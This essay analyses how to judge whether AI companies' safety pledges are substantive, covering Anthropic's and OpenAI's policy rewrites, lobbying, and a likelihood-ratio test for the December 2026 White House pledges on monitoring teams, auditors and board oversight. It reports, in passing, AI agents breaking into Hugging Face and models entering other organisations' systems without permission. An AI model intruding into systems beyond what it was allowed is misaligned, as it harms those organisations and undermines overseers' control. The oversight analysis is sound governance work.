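Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason for ending the pledge. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It now divides its plans into measures it will take regardless of what others do, such as maintaining its current protections, and recommendations for the whole industry that it won't follow alone.

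The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when critics would most want somebody to stop. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its competitors itself. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which commits it only to considering a pause, so it could decide not to pause without breaking that commitment.

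*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI, compares the old and new policies. They note that the broadened exception had already made the pause conditional in principle, although many people took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. The old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They acknowledge that an actual pause would have been a more credible signal of danger than a report admitting high risk.

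On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the policy's next threshold for automating research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. A company that wanted to escape a rule would act at such a moment, but so might one that had just learned, by coming close to the threshold, that the rule was badly drafted. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on much the same risk, which gives some support to the second reading. Dated drafts of version 3.0 would help decide between the two.

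OpenAI's history is harder to code because the company maintains two documents at once. The *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, forbids releasing a model with "high" dangerous abilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and requires safeguards during development at the "critical" level. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that the same update included a clause, weaker by the test above, that let OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

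The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI wrote in 2026 to satisfy the law omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level, according to Not For Private Gain. That commitment survives in the older framework, which remains in force, but California can enforce only the weaker new one. Not For Private Gain also notes that OpenAI was supposed to update the older framework before any model became critical, but designated Astra as critical before doing so. By then OpenAI had begun a rewrite, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates to August. When the new version appears, a coder can check whether it would have required the slowdown that OpenAI chose in August 2026.

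The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies made theirs depend on what competitors do. Its seven reviewers call this a "moving goalpost". One of them, Stuart Russell, says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The institute urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and finds it unclear which body at the company could halt a release against executives' wishes. The institute judges the four companies together, so its report doesn't show which clause each one changed. Deleting a pledge and adding an exception for reckless competitors both count as weakening, but a pledge with that exception still binds a company whose competitors behave well.

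### Lobbying and public calls for regulation

A company that says it can't promise to pause because of careless competitors should want a law that binds them all, since that would remove the obstacle. Its lobbying is therefore a way to test the reason it gives for rewriting its pledge. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Williams and Freund think Anthropic advocates for such laws less than its own reasoning implies it should. The Future of Life Institute finds that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements don't match the companies' positions on legislation.

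OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers write and follow safety plans, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that developers working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. The first two positions are consistent, but the third fits them less well because it would have relieved developers of state rules without putting binding federal ones in their place.

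Political donations are a second source of evidence, but they need to be attributed carefully. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, though they show what one of its leaders wants. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about 0.015 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June, so the expense itself is negligible. The donation could do Anthropic more harm by offending politicians who win anyway.

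Federal lobbying reports are limited evidence because they give a company's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took. Letters to legislators, testimony and proposed amendments do show its position. The positions of trade associations are also worth collecting, since a company can stay silent while its association opposes a bill.

Opposing a bad bill is consistent with wanting a good one, as companies accused of hypocrisy usually reply, so opposition to a single bill is weak evidence that a company's support for regulation is insincere. Its later behaviour is better evidence. A company that objects only to a bill's details should propose specific changes and, if legislators accept them, support the bill or at least stop fighting it. Anthropic came close to this with SB 1047. It asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's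 benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed the narrower SB 53. A company that objects only to state rules should back a federal bill with comparable duties, and work as hard for it as it did to stop the state bill. A company that opposes every bill, each time for a different reason, probably doesn't want a law.

Amendments need the same coding as pledges, because a company can ask for changes that leave a bill with nothing to enforce and then endorse what remains. Support can also commit a company to little new, as when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks that the leading developers had already published. A law can even help a large developer if smaller competitors find it harder to comply. The best evidence of a substantive response would be support for a bill that burdens the company more than its competitors, given while the vote is still close.

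Anthropic has made its advocacy somewhat easier to check. When it justifies going ahead with a dangerous model partly by pointing to its competitors, its policy requires the risk report to describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Readers can compare that account with the company's letters on each bill and its political spending.

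## A test for the AI pledges made to the White House in December 2026

Researchers usually start checking a pledge years after the company made it, so they have to reconstruct what the company was doing beforehand. In December 2026, six companies made AI safety pledges that fall due within two months. An analyst can therefore record each company's starting point and choose the test before the results come in.

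The pledges grew out of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Donald Trump's term for AI). Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up. Each company would:

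1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and make sure they do not break into other systems
2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this

The accord had no penalties or timeline, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding".

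The new promises concern who checks the company, whereas the eight that companies made to the White House in 2023 mostly concerned what they would do with their models and tell the public, such as labelling AI-generated images. But the 2023 promises already included testing by outside experts, and five of the six new signatories had made them (xAI had not). If one of those five starts such testing now, it may only be keeping its older promise.

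### Five pledges and the least that would satisfy them

On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published deadlines that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five pledges that remain voluntary. The table shows how a company could satisfy each pledge with little effort, and what would be better evidence.

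| Pledge | Least that would satisfy it | Evidence of real effort | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety, by December 31 | Rename an existing team | Staff moved from product work, with power to stop an experiment | The team notices incidents before outsiders do |
| Hire an external auditor, by December 31 | Sign a contract for a narrow review | Access to internal models, and freedom to publish | The auditor finds faults, and a later check finds them repaired |
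| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls, by December 31 | List work already under way | Specific controls, each with a date and a budget | The controls work on the promised dates |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls, by January 31 | Write down current practice | Standards that some current systems fail, followed by repairs | Outside testers defeat the controls less often |
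| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, by January 31 | Intend to meet | A meeting with the auditor, early enough to affect a decision | The committee changes a release or an experiment |

The last pledge is almost impossible to break, because a company that never holds the meeting can say it aimed to. The pledge on internal teams also seems looser than the September accord, in which the companies agreed to have a team check whether the controls work. A team that "monitors model safety" could consist of the people who run those controls, who would then be checking their own work.

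A new team may also lack authority. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI's staff saw the danger, but their warnings didn't change what the company did. The best evidence that a monitoring team influences a company's decisions would be a dated warning followed by a change of plan.

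The auditing pledge leaves most of its important terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not say who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is accurate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible audit market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. In Gujarat, plants paid their auditors too little to cover a proper audit, so an analyst should ask how much each AI developer pays its auditors.

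Another risk is that a company might ask its new auditor to help write its standards, because it has to hire the auditor a month before it needs to have them. The auditor would then be judging controls it had helped to design, which is one of the conflicts Desai warns about. The pledges also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### What to record before the deadlines

For each pledge, the analyst needs a source that the company doesn't control and a record of where the company started.

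| Pledge | Outside source | Baseline to record now |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Professional profiles and interviews with former staff | Who does safety work, in which job and under which manager |
| External auditor | The auditor's own account of its scope, fee and refused requests | Every outside evaluator already in place, and its terms |
| Roadmap | Tests of released models through ordinary customer accounts | Saved copies of current plans, and the controls already in use |
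| Internal standards | Outside evaluators, and organisations whose systems a model has entered | Current written standards, and how often outside testers defeat the controls |
| Board committee | Sworn testimony and court records | The committee's members, powers and meetings over the past year |

The baseline should also include a list of the year's known incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Companies that monitor more closely find more incidents, so a count is less useful than a record of when each incident began, when the company noticed it and whether someone else noticed first. Better monitoring should shorten the time before the company notices an incident and raise the share of incidents that it notices first.

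Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already took some of the accord's measures in some form or had previously promised them. If a company hired its auditor before the pledge, still having that auditor on December 31 is not a response to the pledge.

- **Anthropic** has had a team from the evaluator METR working inside the company since October, and it pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it.
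- **OpenAI** announced arrangements with four outside assessors in November. Its nonprofit's board already had a safety committee.
- **Google and Meta** gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in 2026, but only for a single exercise. The analyst still has to find out whether either has a continuing arrangement.
- **Nvidia and SpaceX** need the most work. Neither Nvidia nor xAI was among the four developers in METR's exercise, and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's last survey. That doesn't show that they lack safety teams or auditors.

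Meta's starting point deserves a particularly close look, because a company that helps write a pledge can choose terms it already meets. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports beginning with *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

The analyst should record two baselines, one for the day before the accord and one for the day before the deadlines. OpenAI's November arrangements predate the December pledge, so they can't be a response to it. They could be a response to the accord, and OpenAI presented them as one, though its chief executive had separately promised broader access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also started after the accord, but Anthropic's chief executive had promised "employee-like" access that went well beyond the accord's terms, so the accord probably doesn't explain the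 arrangement.

None of the deadlines had passed by December 6. If "hire" means "pay", Anthropic's contract with Accenture already satisfies the auditing pledge, but Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, would not count because it takes no fee. An unpaid evaluator is probably more independent, so counting only paid contracts would favor the less independent arrangement.

### Companies that did not sign

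Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious comparison group. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. If the six signatories hire auditors and these two do not, the accord may be the reason.

If exactly six of the eight companies hired auditors, and hiring was unrelated to signing, the chance that those six would be the signatories is 1 in 28, or about 3.6 percent, because there are 28 ways to choose the two that didn't hire one. Such a match would be weaker evidence that the pledge led companies to hire auditors than if the White House had picked the signatories by lot, because companies chose whether to sign, and one that already planned to hire an auditor had less reason to refuse.

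The comparison could also understate the accord's effect. Microsoft and Amazon face much of the same pressure as the signatories, and they might hire auditors because the signatories did. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic, so they also have reasons to care how their partners' audits turn out. If all eight companies hired auditors, the accord might have changed nothing or might have influenced all of them, and difference-in-differences would give an estimated effect of zero either way.

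Chinese developers and France's Mistral did not sign either, but they answer to different governments and sell to partly different customers. Comparing how each signatory handles different risks may be more useful. If Google tightens its control over AI agents but does nothing new about a risk that the accord leaves out, that would suggest the accord, or the hacking incidents behind it, influenced Google.

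The test can show whether these companies changed their operations under pressure, but it probably can't show how much of the change was due to the accord. Duball lists several other pressures on the companies at the time, including security incidents, calls to slow development and a class action against OpenAI. California has since sued OpenAI as well.

### Weighing the signs by likelihood

Six companies are too few for averages to reveal much, so the analyst has to judge each company by the signs it gives. The calculation starts with the odds that the response is substantive and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

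new odds = old odds × (probability of the sign if substantive / probability of the sign if symbolic)

Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that a company's response is substantive. Suppose also that the company has an 80 percent chance of hiring an auditor by the deadline if its response is substantive, and still a 60 percent chance if it is symbolic, because officials are watching and a contract is cheap. Hiring an auditor then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.33, which raises the probability of a substantive response only from 50 percent to 1.33 / 2.33, or 57 percent.

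By contrast, if a company let an evaluator publish an embarrassing finding, the ratio of 10 suggested earlier (0.5 / 0.05) would raise belief from 50 to 91 percent.

The table ranks the available signs in this way. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Each row starts from even odds and assumes the company had not already taken the step.

| Sign | Probability if substantive | Probability if symbolic | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
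|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor publishes a damaging finding that the company could have kept quiet | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| Company accepts a costly delay because its auditor or board committee asked for one | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 88% |
| Contract lets the auditor publish without the company's approval | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 77% |
| A repeat test finds that the company repaired the faults | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 75% |
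| Roadmap gives specific controls and dates | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 67% |
| Company hires an auditor by December 31 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 57% |
| Board committee meets by January 31 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Company announces a safety team by December 31 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 53% |

The three weakest signs are all things the companies were asked to do. All six could meet every deadline, and outsiders would know little more about which responses are substantive.

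Missing a deadline would be more informative than meeting it. If a company hires no auditor by December 31, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and belief falls from 50 to 33 percent, whereas meeting the deadline would raise it by only 7 points.

These ratios depend on what each company was doing before the pledge. Anthropic already has outside evaluators, so it will have them on December 31 whether its response to the new pledge is substantive or symbolic. The ratio for that sign is therefore about 1, and it should not change the analyst's estimate. If SpaceX announced outside evaluators, that would be stronger evidence, provided the analyst confirmed that it had none before.

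Analysts should be careful about multiplying the ratios for several signs. Three independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.33, would raise belief from 50 to 70 percent. But a company might announce its team, auditor and roadmap in a single press release to satisfy the White House. Once the analyst knows that the company wanted to meet the deadline, the second and third items add little evidence, and belief should stay much closer to 57 percent, the result for one sign.

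The strongest signs also depend on the estimates that are hardest to make. If a company making a symbolic response would allow publication of a damaging report 15 percent of the time instead of 5, publication would raise belief that the response is substantive to 77 percent instead of 91. Analysts should write down these small probabilities before December 31 and compare them first if they disagree about a verdict.

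### When to look again

On January 1 and February 1, 2027, the analyst should check only whether each company has done what its pledges literally require. Any verdict on effort should be provisional then, because an auditor hired on December 31 will not have had time to find anything.

The end of June 2027 is a reasonable date for judging effort, because six months is long enough for an auditor to complete a first review. By then Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia should also have sent shareholders their annual meeting documents, which describe their board committees.

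A verdict of "substantive" is harder to defend if the new team consists of the same people doing the same jobs, the auditor helped design the controls, the contract excludes models that the company uses only internally, or the company misses a roadmap date without explaining why. A verdict of "symbolic" should change if the company accepts a costly delay at its auditor's request, gives the auditor the right to publish, or moves staff and computing power from products to the promised controls. If a company already had everything it promised and added nothing, the right label is "no change", which is not a criticism if its existing controls were good.

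Results take longer to judge. In January 2028 the analyst can compare the incidents of 2027 with the list from 2026, and check whether the auditors are still in place after public attention has faded. A serious incident before then would be a reason to check earlier. If a company has spent heavily on its team and auditor but still learns of break-ins from the victims, its response is a case of means-ends decoupling.
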